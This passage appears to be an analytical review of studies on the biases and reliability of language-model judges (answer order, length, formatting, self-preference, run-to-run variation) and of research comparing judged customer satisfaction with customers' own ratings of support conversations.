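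The usual remedy for position bias is to run the judge in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this with five judges. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, agreement with people rose by 0.7 to 4.7 points, and only the largest gain, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, was statistically significant. On LLMBar, a test that pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially attractive one, agreement fell by 1.5 to 11 points. Part of that fall comes from the scoring. One answer is always better on LLMBar, so a tie counts as a mistake, whereas a judge run in only one order gets some of the disputed pairs right. A support team can treat such ties as "no clear difference" and have a person read them.

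Soumik also showed the five judges pairs of identical answers, and the position effect was at most 0.04 for each judge, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is probably too easy a test, because a judge can call identical answers a tie, whereas order biases verdicts when two different answers are close in quality.

### Length and polish

Norman and colleagues measured length bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, far smaller than the effects in studies from 2023. They warn that the result may not hold for other rubrics, since they used only one for comparing pairs.

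Soumik's results are a stronger reason for caution, because all five of his judges were also among the 21. A model rewrote 50 answers at about 2.8 times their length without adding facts, so an impartial judge should have called each original and its longer version a tie. In another set of pairs, one answer used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and the other gave the same content in plain prose. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other one.

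| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

The results most likely conflict because the answer pairs differed. MT-Bench answers vary in correctness and many other ways, so the correlation with length can be close to zero even if length decides between answers that are otherwise nearly equal. Soumik removed the other differences, so the judges could react only to length. Claude preferred the shorter answer in a net six of 50 pairs, which is too few to support much of a conclusion. All five judges could still recognize a complete answer, choosing the full version in 88% to 100% of pairs when Soumik cut the other to about 40% of its length.

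The markdown effect was larger than the length effect for every judge except Llama. People might also prefer markdown because it is easier to read, so two annotators compared 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap is wide, but the human comparison was small and newer models may behave differently.

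Current models also appear to favor longer answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answer 620 clinical questions from practicing US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, even after the researchers accounted for which model wrote it and where it appeared in the list. The answers were not padded, and completeness was one of the grading criteria, so longer answers may have deserved some of that advantage. But the paper, *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, also describes earlier research by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long responses still scored well when paired with unrelated questions. A support team could not rely on a judge with that weakness to check whether a reply made sense.

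The effect of a confident tone is harder to test this way. Deleting every "probably" from a reply makes it worse if the assistant was unsure, because the edited reply misleads the customer. A fair test would have to vary only hedges that carry no information. Soumik's experiment covered only markdown, not tone.

The simplest remedy for formatting bias is to strip the formatting from every reply before judging. Soumik recommends either this or telling the judge to ignore formatting. Asking for step-by-step analysis before the verdict also helped partly, reducing the markdown effect from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. None of his strategies reliably reduced length bias across all the judges.

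### Grading the same reply again

Most of these experiments compare two answers, while a support team usually grades one reply at a time. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source tool for that case, released by the research institute RAND. It rewrites a graded reply in several ways and checks whether the judge still gives the expected verdict. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Llama 4 model as judges. On two of the benchmarks, FORTRESS and HarmBench, the judges give a yes/no verdict on harmful content, and on PERSUADE they score student essays from 1 to 6. The table shows how often the verdict matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges.

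| Change to the reply | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated runs) | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Blank lines, spaces or indentation | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer, same content | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Rewritten so that the verdict should flip | 50% | 63% | – |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changing the layout reduces judges' accuracy more than changing the wording. The HarmBench column supports this, but the FORTRESS column shows the opposite, and on PERSUADE the judges did no better on unchanged essays than on rearranged ones. The tool compares each verdict with an expected label, so its percentages mix the judge's ordinary mistakes with its reaction to the change. Each test also started from only ten replies. Scores are lowest on the six-point scale, which may be a reason to prefer yes/no verdicts, but an exact match is also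 harder with six options than with two.

The bottom row may be the most worrying for a team that uses a judge as a gate. When a model rewrote replies so that the correct verdict reversed, the judges gave the new correct verdict only 50% to 63% of the time. In a similar test on records of AI agents at work, Claude Opus 4.5 missed the violation in 5 of the 16 records where a model had planted one. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake, flagging 4 of 16 records where the agent's conduct should have passed.

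Changing the judge prompt is another way to test a judge on the same material. When Ansari and colleagues removed their five written criteria and asked for a ranking on overall quality, the judges still agreed with their earlier choice on 91.5% of pairs, but they reproduced the full ranking of eight answers only 16% of the time, mostly because answers of similar quality changed places. Prompts can matter much more. In Soumik's MT-Bench test, Claude Sonnet 4 matched human preferences 58% of the time with a minimal prompt and 69.5% with criteria, step-by-step analysis and both answer orders, which moved it from last of the five judges to a tie for second. The rating scale is also part of the prompt, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes sensitivity to the number of points on the scale among its measures of bias. A team that rewrites its judge prompt should therefore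 regrade some old conversations, as it would after switching judges.

Even with the same prompt and reply, a judge's verdict can vary between runs. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) warned that a single output hides this variation and gives a false sense of reliability. The variation depends largely on temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of a model's output. According to studies that Norman and colleagues cite, judges repeat their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In Norman and colleagues' own runs at temperature 0, repeat reliability averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Taking the majority verdict from several runs reduces random variation but does not correct a consistent preference, such as the one in the answer-order example.

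### When a judge prefers its own answers

If a company uses the same model to write replies and to grade them, the judge may favor its own work. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tests for this by comparing the judge's score for its own answer with an independent "gold" judgment of the same answer. According to the paper, comparing the scores a judge gives its own answers with those it gives others' answers would confuse favoritism with quality, since a strong model's answers may be better.

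*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but mostly because those answers were correct. Harmful self-preference, where a judge prefers its own wrong answer, occurred mainly on questions the judge could not solve.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even those cases overstate the bias, because a judge that cannot solve a question may choose almost at random. For questions the judge had answered wrongly, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge chose that answer just as often, they attributed the choice to the difficulty of the question rather than to self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this control. On the knowledge test MMLU, Llama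 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance of winning, only 0.3 points above the control. The larger Llama 3.3 70B gave its own a 65% chance, 23 points above the control. The effect is therefore sizable in some of the more capable models despite the low average, though most of the models in the study are now old.

Ansari and colleagues tested recent models in a different way. They kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. Take the answer that model *j* wrote to one question, and let *R* with subscript *k* be the place that judge *k* gives it, where 1 is best. With *J* judges, the bias of judge *j* on that question works out as

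$$\text{bias}_j = \frac{\sum_{k \neq j} R_k}{J-1} - R_j$$

Self-preference bias is the average rank an answer gets from the other judges minus the rank it gets from the model that wrote it. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was smaller in simulated doctor-patient consultations, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on conversation length.

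The measure separates favoritism from quality fairly well. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the other judges also ranked its answers highest, and its bias was 0.97 places. The Qwen models usually ranked their own answers low, but still higher than the other judges did.

However, this comparison cannot show that a model was wrong to rank its own answers higher. A model that favors a certain treatment will recommend it and will also rank answers that recommend it highly. If that treatment is the best one, the other judges' rankings are mistaken. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when the paper appeared, so nobody yet knows how much of the 1.22 places is error.

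However, a judge doesn't always score models from its own family generously. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared a judge's scores for legal answers with those of human experts on a five-point scale. The judge scored GPT-5.4, from its own family, 0.70 points lower than the experts did, and scored the other models 0.48 points lower on average. This is one model in one field, and −0.70 is not unusual, since the gaps for the other models ranged from −1.04 to +0.36.

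The dispute is partly about what counts as bias. Much of the self-preference in older studies can be explained by the judges' own answers being good and by the judges' confusion on hard questions, but a team choosing between products should still guard against the rest. In the medical study, the second-ranked through sixth-ranked models were within 1.25 places of each other, so a single judge that moves its own answer up by 1.22 places could change which of those models the team buys.

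Hiding the authors' names does not solve the problem, since judges in the main test showed a bias of 1.24 places without seeing them. Showing the names reduced the bias slightly, to 1.15 places, and removing the written criteria left it nearly unchanged at 1.26. Ansari and colleagues cite work by Pombal and colleagues in which self-preference persisted even with yes/no criteria, which leave less room for taste. Step-by-step reasoning has a mixed record. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, while Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent results, with some Qwen models becoming more biased.

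Using a judge from another company is more promising. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. That average includes each model's ranking of its own answer. Together with the 1.22 figure, it implies that a model favors answers from other models in its family by about 1.2 places and its own by about 1.4. Switching to a cheaper judge from the same vendor would therefore remove little of the bias. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several families.

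### Correcting several biases with human labels

Swapping the order and choosing another vendor each address a different bias. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes a method, CaLLM, that corrects many biases together after the judge gives its verdicts. Suppose a judge reports 80% confidence whenever it favors the longer answer, but people choose that answer only 60% of the time. Calibration lowers the judge's confidence for that group of comparisons to about 60%. CaLLM does this for many groups at once, including groups nobody has named, which it looks for in a numerical representation of the texts.

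On five sets of paired answers, the median reduction in error was about 64% for groups defined by position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best competing methods, which included averaging over both orders and adjusting for length, reduced it by 36%, 22% and 31% respectively. The judge's accuracy rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average. Specifying which groups to check reduced the length error by about another third.

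CaLLM needs human labels, and it did best on the largest datasets, which have tens of thousands of comparisons. On one small dataset, two simpler methods of correcting for answer order did better than CaLLM until it had information about the position groups. CaLLM works only for comparisons between two answers. It also treats human preferences as correct, so if the labelers like padded answers, the calibrated judge will favor them too.

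Regression offers a way to diagnose such biases. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, estimates the quality of the models and the biases of the judge together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, explain the approach at UK AISI. For a judge and a person who grade the same answers from two models, one of them the judge's own, a simplified version is

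$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{judge} + \beta_2\,\text{own} + \beta_3\,(\text{judge} \times \text{own})$$

Here *φ* is an underlying score that the statistical model converts into a grade, "judge" marks grades from the judge, and "own" marks answers by the judge's own model. The coefficient *β*₁ measures the judge's general leniency, *β*₂ the difference between the two models' answers, and *β*₃ any extra credit the judge gives its own model's answers. A team can add a term for length. Both papers demonstrate the method on simulated data, so they show that it can recover a bias but don't measure the size of the bias in any real judge.

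### What carries over to one live conversation

A team grading the single reply a customer received can ignore answer order, which matters only when there are two or more answers. Length, layout, the wording of the judge prompt and variation between runs still matter, most of all in routing.

Self-preference is harder to detect in single scores. In the medical study, which used a scale from 0 to 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points higher than the other judges did, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own 0.75 points lower. Terra still ranked its own answer above 94% of the others, so its low scores probably reflect a strict use of the scale. A steady shift matters little until the team replaces the assistant with a model from another family, when part of any change in the scores may come from the judge's preference between the two families.

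A judge deciding whether a customer was upset is grading a person's words, so a preference for its own style has little effect. The team can still test the judge by correcting typos or removing stray line breaks in the customer's messages, but it should keep capital letters and exclamation marks, since they may express anger. The team should also run the judge twice on the unchanged conversations to see how often verdicts change without any edits. If 3% of verdicts change between those two runs and 9% change after the edits, the edits account for roughly 6 percentage points.

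## Studies that compare judged satisfaction with customers' own ratings

A judge that gives the same verdict after someone corrects the customer's typos is consistent, but it may still miss how the customer felt if the messages don't show it. Many companies ask customers for a rating from 1 to 5, called CSAT (customer satisfaction), in a short survey at the end of a support chat. A few researchers have run judges on conversations with CSAT ratings and compared the two scores.

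Adding more human labelers cannot replace a comparison with customers' own ratings. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents a questionnaire on how reliable people find a chatbot's output. It does not report agreement between raters, because an observer can give only their own impression.

Two studies from the summer of 2026 compare language models' judgments of satisfaction with customers' own ratings of real support conversations. Their authors work for Dimension Labs, which sells this kind of annotation, so they have a commercial interest in the results. The studies include enough figures for readers to check the main claims, some of which are weaker than they first appear.

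### Tone and satisfaction at a fundraising platform

*What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) covers 70,450 support conversations at an online fundraising platform from November 2025 to April 2026. GPT-5.4 judged each conversation under separate prompts for the tone of the customer's messages (positive, neutral or negative), the customer's satisfaction (1 to 5), and whether the customer had reported a concrete problem. The model had access only to the conversation. Customers had rated 3,911 of the conversations, or 5.55%.

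Predicted satisfaction correlated with customers' ratings at 0.47, and judged tone correlated with them at 0.36. Part of this difference came from the study's design, because the tone judge had only three values to choose from and the satisfaction judge was asked to predict the rating itself. A team that wants to know about satisfaction can likewise ask the judge to predict it instead of asking about tone.

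Correlations don't tell a team how many unhappy customers it would find. Only 355 of the rated conversations had a low rating, which Potteiger defines as 1, 2 or 3. The paper's precision and recall figures translate into roughly these counts:

| | Satisfaction judge | Tone judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low ratings caught | 110 | 106 |
| Low ratings missed | 245 | 249 |
| False alarms | 106 | 261 |
| Good ratings left unflagged | 3,450 | 3,295 |

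Both judges missed about seven in ten of the customers who gave a low rating. The satisfaction judge did better only because it raised far fewer false alarms: about half of its flags were correct, compared with 29% of the tone judge's. It agreed with the customer in 91% of cases, the same as a judge that never flagged anyone. Cohen's kappa works out to about 0.34 for satisfaction and 0.22 for tone. (The paper gives the tone judge's agreement as 74%, which doesn't fit its other figures. The counts above give 87%.)

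Of the roughly 367 customers whose tone the judge labeled negative, about 260 gave the support a 4 or 5. Many were probably annoyed by the problem that made them write but pleased with the help they got. Potteiger did not check the tone labels against human labels, so some may be wrong. But even a judge that could tell perfectly whether a customer was upset would have trouble predicting the ratings of customers who complain and then give a 5.

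A team could catch more unhappy customers by also flagging predicted 4s. About 20% of customers with a predicted 4 gave a low rating, compared with about 3% of those with a predicted 5. Based on these rounded figures, flagging everything below 5 would catch roughly three quarters of the low ratings, and about a quarter of the flags would be correct. Precision would be almost as high as the tone judge's, and recall would be more than twice as high. This is stronger evidence for the satisfaction judge than the correlations are. The team would, however, have to review about a quarter of all rated conversations.

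Some of the dissatisfied customers the judge missed showed no sign of dissatisfaction in the conversation. One asked for a refund after a double charge, and the judge recorded a neutral tone and predicted a satisfaction rating of 4. The customer gave a 1 and called the experience "a definite run around". Another customer gave a 1 after a polite exchange about a refund and called the process "too convoluted". Both customers left these comments with their ratings, after the conversation, so the judge did not have access to them.

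### When tone and satisfaction disagree

Potteiger found that tone and predicted satisfaction disagree in 44% of the 70,450 conversations. He concludes that a customer sentiment dashboard cannot serve as a satisfaction dashboard.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the 44% disagreement rate overstates the conflict. In about 80% of the disagreements, the customer's tone was neutral and the predicted satisfaction was 4 or 5. A customer who asks how to delete a duplicate campaign, gets an answer and leaves without showing any feeling can easily be satisfied. The conflict is clearer when the tone is negative and the predicted satisfaction is high, which happened in 5,966 conversations, or 8.5%. The reverse, a positive tone with low predicted satisfaction, was rare.

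The tone label and the predicted satisfaction also come from the same model, so a disagreement between them cannot show which is right. Only the customers' own ratings can, and these differed among customers whose tone was labelled neutral. Those with high predicted satisfaction gave an average rating of 4.3. Those with low predicted satisfaction and a reported problem gave an average of 3.3, and 46% of them gave a low rating.

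The third prompt, about concrete problems, helps a product team find faults that it would not find from tone or satisfaction. The judge found a reported problem in about three quarters of conversations, including nearly 21,000 where the customer sounded positive. Satisfied customers who had reported a problem rated the support about as highly as satisfied customers who hadn't (4.65 and 4.57 on average). This is not surprising, since people usually contact support because something is wrong.

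### Why the judge and the customer gave different scores

*Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) looked more closely at individual disagreements. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to judge 8,880 support sessions at a global consumer-goods firm, either chats with an automated assistant or recorded phone calls. Customers had rated 537 of these sessions. In the larger group of these, which customers rated inside the chat, the judge's overall satisfaction score correlated with the customer's at 0.65.

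This correlation is higher than Potteiger's 0.47, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 is the better judge. At the fundraising platform, 70% of the ratings were 5s, and correlations tend to be lower when most values are the same. The ratings at the consumer-goods firm were probably more spread out.

The judge also scored the customer's effort and their satisfaction with the agent, the outcome and the product. Hong and Potteiger hoped these four scores would explain what a single rating leaves out, but most were nearly the same as the overall score, which correlated at 0.94 with the outcome score and 0.85 with the agent score. On the sessions where the judge gave every score, the overall score alone correlated with the customer's rating at 0.67, and combining it with the other four lowered the correlation to 0.65.

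One reason may be that a single prompt produced all the scores, which tends to make them consistent. Potteiger's separate prompts avoid this. Support contacts that go well in one respect may also tend to go well in the others. The study cannot separate these explanations, so a dashboard with five satisfaction scores from one prompt may contain little more information than a single score would.

Hong and Potteiger then read all 83 in-chat sessions in which the judge's score and the customer's differed by two points or more. They sorted the reasons as follows:

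| Reason for the difference | Sessions | Judge's score, compared with the customer's |
|---|---|---|
| Problem unresolved, but the customer valued the handling or the next step | 29 | Lower |
| Polished conversation, but the customer's task was unfinished | 23 | Higher |
| Assistant misunderstood or misdirected the request | 13 | Higher in 10, lower in 3 |
| Trouble with the product or a process, such as a failed verification code | 8 | Lower |
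| Rating didn't match the customer's own words | 6 | Higher in 4, lower in 2 |
| Too little relevant text | 4 | Higher in 2, lower in 2 |

The 23 polished conversations are the judge's clearest failures. In one, a customer asked where to buy a 1.8 kg pack, and the assistant kept offering general guidance. The judge predicted a 4 because the assistant was fluent and courteous, but the customer gave a 1. The problem was visible in the transcript, so asking the judge a narrower question, such as whether the last reply answered what the customer had asked, might have caught it.

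It is less clear that the judge was wrong in the 29 unresolved cases. One customer reported that a large bag had not arrived with the rest of an order. The assistant couldn't fix this but took down the details, and the customer gave a 5 where the judge had predicted a 2. The judge was far off about how the customer felt about the contact, but the 2 may be closer to the truth about whether the customer got the missing bag, which the customer didn't know either when the chat ended. A customer's rating is therefore also a proxy for whether the company helped. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) found the same gap with simulated customers, where 57.5% of the conversations that a human panel rated as satisfactory had failed the customer's task.

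The six sessions where the rating contradicted the customer's words show that ratings contain ordinary mistakes. One customer called the assistant very helpful but gave it a 1, explaining that they had just wanted to press something.

The reasons in the table are tentative, because the researchers looked for them only after they knew the scores differed. They don't report reading sessions where the judge and the customer agreed in the same way, so polished but unfinished conversations may be common there too. They propose a new score for whether the customer completed the task, but they haven't tested whether it improves the predictions.

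### Removing the disagreements raises any correlation

Hong and Potteiger also report that the correlation rises from 0.65 to 0.811 when they exclude sessions where the judge and the customer differ by three points or more, and to 0.914 when they exclude those with a difference of two points or more. They acknowledge that this doesn't validate the judge, because nobody could have identified those sessions without first knowing the customers' ratings. But they say that 0.65 understates how well the judge and the customers agree.

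Removing the disagreements would raise the correlation even if the judge were guessing. Suppose the judge and the customer each pick a number from 1 to 5 at random. All 25 pairs of scores are equally likely, and the correlation is zero. In 12 of these pairs the scores differ by two or more. After removing them, each score has a variance of 22/13 and the average squared difference *d*² between the two scores is 8/13. Since both scores have the same mean and variance, the correlation is

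$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } d^2}{2 \times \text{variance}} = 1 - \frac{8/13}{2 \times 22/13} \approx 0.82$$

Removing only the differences of three or more gives a correlation of 0.50. Real ratings aren't spread evenly over the scale, so these correlations aren't exact baselines for the study. They still show how little the higher figures mean, so 0.65 is the result to use.

The agreement rates also depend on the sample. In 81 cases with a longer follow-up survey, the judge came within one point of the customer 94% of the time, which is the figure given in the paper's summary of its results. In the larger in-chat sample, 83 of 385 sessions differed by two points or more, so the judge was within one point about 78% of the time.

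### Baseball fans who explained their own ratings

Support customers rarely say in the chat what they think of the service. Two studies of baseball fans gave the judge an easier task, because the fans had just been asked to explain their rating. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) used surveys from about 10,000 people who had attended games of five Major League Baseball teams. Each fan rated the day from 0 to 10 and then wrote why. GPT-4.1 predicted the rating from the explanation alone.

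The model's prediction came within one point of the fan's rating 67% of the time and matched it exactly 36% of the time. The correlation between predictions and ratings was 0.82, well above the figures from support conversations. On average, the predictions were about one point too low. Random variation between runs could explain very little of the error, because two runs on the same text gave the same prediction 87% of the time and almost never differed by more than a point.

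The follow-up, *The signal is the ceiling* by Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), tested whether a new prompt or other models would improve on this. The new prompt told the judge to look first for an overall verdict and not to lower the score too much for isolated complaints. This raised the share of scores within one point of the customer's own rating from 67% to 69%. With the same prompt, the newer GPT-5.2 reached 67% and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini 61%.

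The predictions were within one point of the rating two thirds of the time, but so many fans gave high ratings that always predicting 9 would have worked almost as well. Calculated from the study's counts, a program that did this would have been within one point for 65% of fans. It would have been a much worse judge, though, because it would give every unhappy fan a 9. Its average error would be about 2.0 points, compared with 1.22 for the best of the four set-ups.

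Most of the judge's large errors were on comments from fans who had enjoyed the day but wrote about what went wrong. One fan wrote that everything was great except the $40 parking, which was a rip-off, and gave the day a 10. The judge predicted a 5. In the best set-up, the judge's prediction was too low in 86% of the cases where it was off by two points or more. The judge was within one point of the fan's rating for 86% of texts that contained only positive keywords, but for 44% of those that contained only negative ones.

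Hong and colleagues attribute this to people writing mostly about whatever stood out, often a specific annoyance, but rating the whole day, including the parts they never mention. The researchers conclude that no prompt or model can close the whole gap, because some of the information is not in the text. They also consider that language models may have learned from online reviews to associate complaints with low scores. The improvement from the new prompt suggests that this accounts for some of the error, but the study doesn't show how much. It tested only two prompts and three models from one company, which is too few to establish how far the gap can be narrowed.

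*Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) had an automated interviewer ask people about the chatbot they had just used. Their ratings were much more positive than the sentiment a model found in their interview answers, and the two were only weakly correlated.

A complaint in a text therefore doesn't reliably show how the writer would rate the experience. The fans complained but gave high ratings, and some of Potteiger's customers were polite but gave a 1. Because a judge can estimate satisfaction too low or too high, a team can't fix both errors just by making it stricter or more lenient.

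### What a judge can learn from earlier ratings

Some of the information a judge lacks may be about the customer. For example, one customer might give a 5 whenever nothing goes wrong, while another never gives a 5. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge can use information about how a person rates. The researchers, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Meituan, had 90 users' own ratings of 6,474 individual chatbot replies about planning recipes, gifts, trips and learning.

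Scores from judges that saw only the conversation correlated with users' own ratings at just 0.13 to 0.21. Reusing the scores that the same user had given in similar earlier situations produced a correlation of 0.33. When the researchers gave the judge a summary of the user's earlier ratings and preferences and adjusted its scores to the user's habits, the correlation rose to 0.36.

These correlations are low partly because the judge was Qwen3-8B, a small model. On a subset of 20 users, the personalized method reached 0.42 with GPT-5.4-mini. Ratings of single replies are also harder to predict than ratings of whole conversations. Most of the users were students. But all the methods were compared using the same small model, and the comparison shows that knowing how a person usually rates can help predict their rating more than reading the reply does. Many support teams don't have past ratings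 for each customer, since most customers never leave one.

*When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) shows that results can vary widely with the feeling being judged. Five models read transcripts of 25 older adults' conversations with a robot and estimated the adults' answers to a questionnaire. The correlation with self-reported satisfaction ranged from 0.18 to 0.65, depending on the model. When estimating whether the conversation had felt strange, all five models tended to predict more comfort for people who reported less. The researchers think the models mistook engagement for comfort. This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because the study had only 25 participants and the question was reverse-scored, so a coding error would produce the same pattern.

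### The case for judging every conversation

Despite these errors, a judge has a large advantage over a survey because it can score every conversation. Customers rated about 6% of the conversations in each of the two Dimension Labs studies. The support-software company Intercom gives a similar figure in *Why an AI-driven Customer Experience Score will replace human-surveyed CSAT*, an undated post on the site of its AI support agent, Fin. The company says its business customers send surveys after 39% of conversations and get answers to 21% of those surveys, so about 8% of conversations are rated.

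Low coverage matters more because the people who answer are not a random sample. Customers decide for themselves whether to answer, and a company may send the survey only when a conversation reaches a proper end, which leaves out anyone who gave up halfway. A random 6% of 70,450 conversations, by contrast, would give a very good estimate of average satisfaction.

Potteiger describes the customers who left ratings as somewhat more positive than the rest, but the paper's counts suggest a large difference. The satisfaction judge gave a low score to 5.6% of the rated conversations and 17% of the unrated ones. If the judge's scores are even roughly comparable across the two groups, the customers who left ratings were much happier than the company's customers overall.

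Hong and Potteiger find a gap in the same direction and present it as proof that the survey overstates satisfaction. They report an average of 3.62 for surveyed customers and 2.91 for the "full census". Both are averages of the judge's scores, though a reader could easily mistake 3.62 for the average rating that customers gave. The 2.91 covers only the 8,343 sessions without a customer rating, and the average for all sessions is about 2.95.

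Using the judge's scores for both groups is the right way to compare them, because it avoids mixing two kinds of measurement. In the in-chat sample, the judge's average was almost identical to the customers', so 3.62 is probably close to what the surveyed customers reported. The 2.91 for people who didn't answer is less certain, because nobody knows whether the judge is equally accurate for them. Most of the ratings came from chats, while the unrated sessions also include phone calls. If the judge scores phone calls or abandoned chats more harshly than those customers would, part of the 0.71-point gap comes from the judge.

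A company could test this by collecting ratings from some of the customers who normally leave none, for example by phoning a random sample of them or paying for replies, and comparing those ratings with the judge's scores for the same conversations. Neither study did this, so although the gap is good evidence that surveys miss many unhappy customers, it is weak evidence of how many they miss.

The satisfaction judge can also help a team choose which conversations to read, even if its average is inaccurate. A team that sees only the ratings knows nothing about the 94% of conversations that customers didn't rate. In Potteiger's data, only 9% of customers who left a rating gave a low one, but about half of the judge's flags among rated conversations were correct, so reading flagged conversations is much better than picking at random. The share of correct flags may well be higher among unrated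 conversations if unhappy customers are more common there.

### The scores that Intercom and ServiceNow sell

Some companies already sell judged satisfaction as a replacement for surveys. They have published only their own claims about these products, mostly about how well the judgments agree with those of support professionals, not customers.

Intercom's Customer Experience Score (CX Score) rates each conversation from 1 to 5 based on whether the issue was resolved, the customer's sentiment and the quality of the service. Fin reports that experienced support agents reviewed 2,000 conversations and that the score matched their judgments with an F-score of 0.8. A later post, Intercom's *CX Scores*, describes a larger set of thousands of conversations, each reviewed by two people where possible, and a requirement that F1 exceed 0.8. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is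 high only when both are high.

Potteiger's satisfaction judge has an F1 of about 0.39 for low ratings. This can be compared only roughly with Intercom's F1, because the judges and conversations differ and Intercom doesn't give the figures behind its score. But one would expect a gap like this, since Intercom tested its judge against reviewers who read the same transcripts, while Potteiger used the customers' own ratings. Intercom doesn't report in either of its posts how often its judge's score matches the customer's rating of the same conversation.

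Intercom compares averages using data from 53 businesses. For conversations handled by human agents, the share with a CX Score of 4 or 5 was 10% lower than the share of survey ratings that high. Intercom attributes the gap to the surveys, because CX Scores were 13% higher on conversations where the customer answered one. This fits the pattern in the Dimension Labs studies. The later post adds that the system defaults to neutral when the evidence is weak. If that means a score of 3, a short conversation with little feeling would count against the business even if the customer was content.

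For conversations handled entirely by Intercom's own AI agent, the result was reversed, and the judge gave higher scores than customers did. Intercom found no sign that survey response explained this. It suggests that people are biased against chatbots, citing an outside study in which participants were less satisfied with a chatbot than with a human agent. That may be part of the explanation, but Hong and Potteiger's 23 polished conversations suggest that the judge may also reward the AI agent's fluent replies and miss that the customer's task is unfinished. Comparing average scores cannot distinguish between these explanations. A company that drops its survey because the judge gives its AI agent higher scores would lose the evidence it needs to do so.

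*Inferred CSAT & Factors LLM*, a July 2025 model card from ServiceNow, describes a judge made by the company, which sells software for company help desks. ServiceNow built the judge by further training Mistral 7B, a small open model, on anonymized support conversations. The company's own staff supplied the labels, so the model learned to predict what an expert reader would say. The card describes no test against customers' ratings. It reports an accuracy of 75% in English and 67% in Japanese, measured on translated conversations.

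According to the card, any such judge is also likely to copy the customer's score instead of assessing the conversation if the survey is still in the transcript. The judge would then look excellent in a validation study on rated conversations but do much worse on the unrated ones it is meant to score. Teams should therefore remove the survey, and any comment the customer left with it, before they run the judge.

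ServiceNow's marketing makes stronger claims than its model card. *Exploring Conversation Insights* lists eliminating bias among the benefits of inferred scores, because they don't depend on who answers a survey. Inferred scores do avoid that bias, but they introduce the judge's own errors, which a company can no longer measure if it stops collecting customer ratings. ServiceNow's product page, *Conversation Insights*, says that the product's output may be inaccurate and that customers are responsible for testing it for their own use.

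Dashboard labels can add to the confusion. ServiceNow's *Sentiment page in Assistant analytics* defines "Overall Sentiment" as the average inferred satisfaction score. A manager could mistake this score for a measure of how customers sound, but the two often differed in Potteiger's data. A clearer label would call the number a model's estimate of satisfaction and state how many customers' own ratings the team has checked it against.

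## Studies in which context changes what the words mean

A customer who writes "that's outrageous" may be angry at a fee or at the assistant that explained it. The right verdict depends on the context, which can include the earlier messages, the speaker's tone, the company's policy and today's date. The table gives seven invented examples of words that should get different verdicts in different conversations.

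| Words in the record | In one conversation | In another |
|---|---|---|
| Customer: "That's outrageous." | The assistant has explained a fee correctly, and the customer is angry at the fee. | The assistant has quoted the wrong fee, and the customer is angry at the reply. |
| Customer: "Get lost, you idiot." | The customer is repeating what a courier said. | The customer is insulting the assistant. |
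| Customer: "Great, thanks a lot." | The refund has gone through. | The assistant has just closed the case without solving it. |
| Customer: "Shorter." | The customer is polishing a draft, and this is the next edit. | The customer has already asked for this twice. |
| Assistant: "You're booked for 03/04." | A British customer asked for 3 April, so the reply is right. | An American customer asked for April 3, so the reply looks wrong. |
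| Assistant: "Yes, you can still return it." | The customer bought it 20 days ago, and the limit is 30 days. | The customer bought it 40 days ago. |
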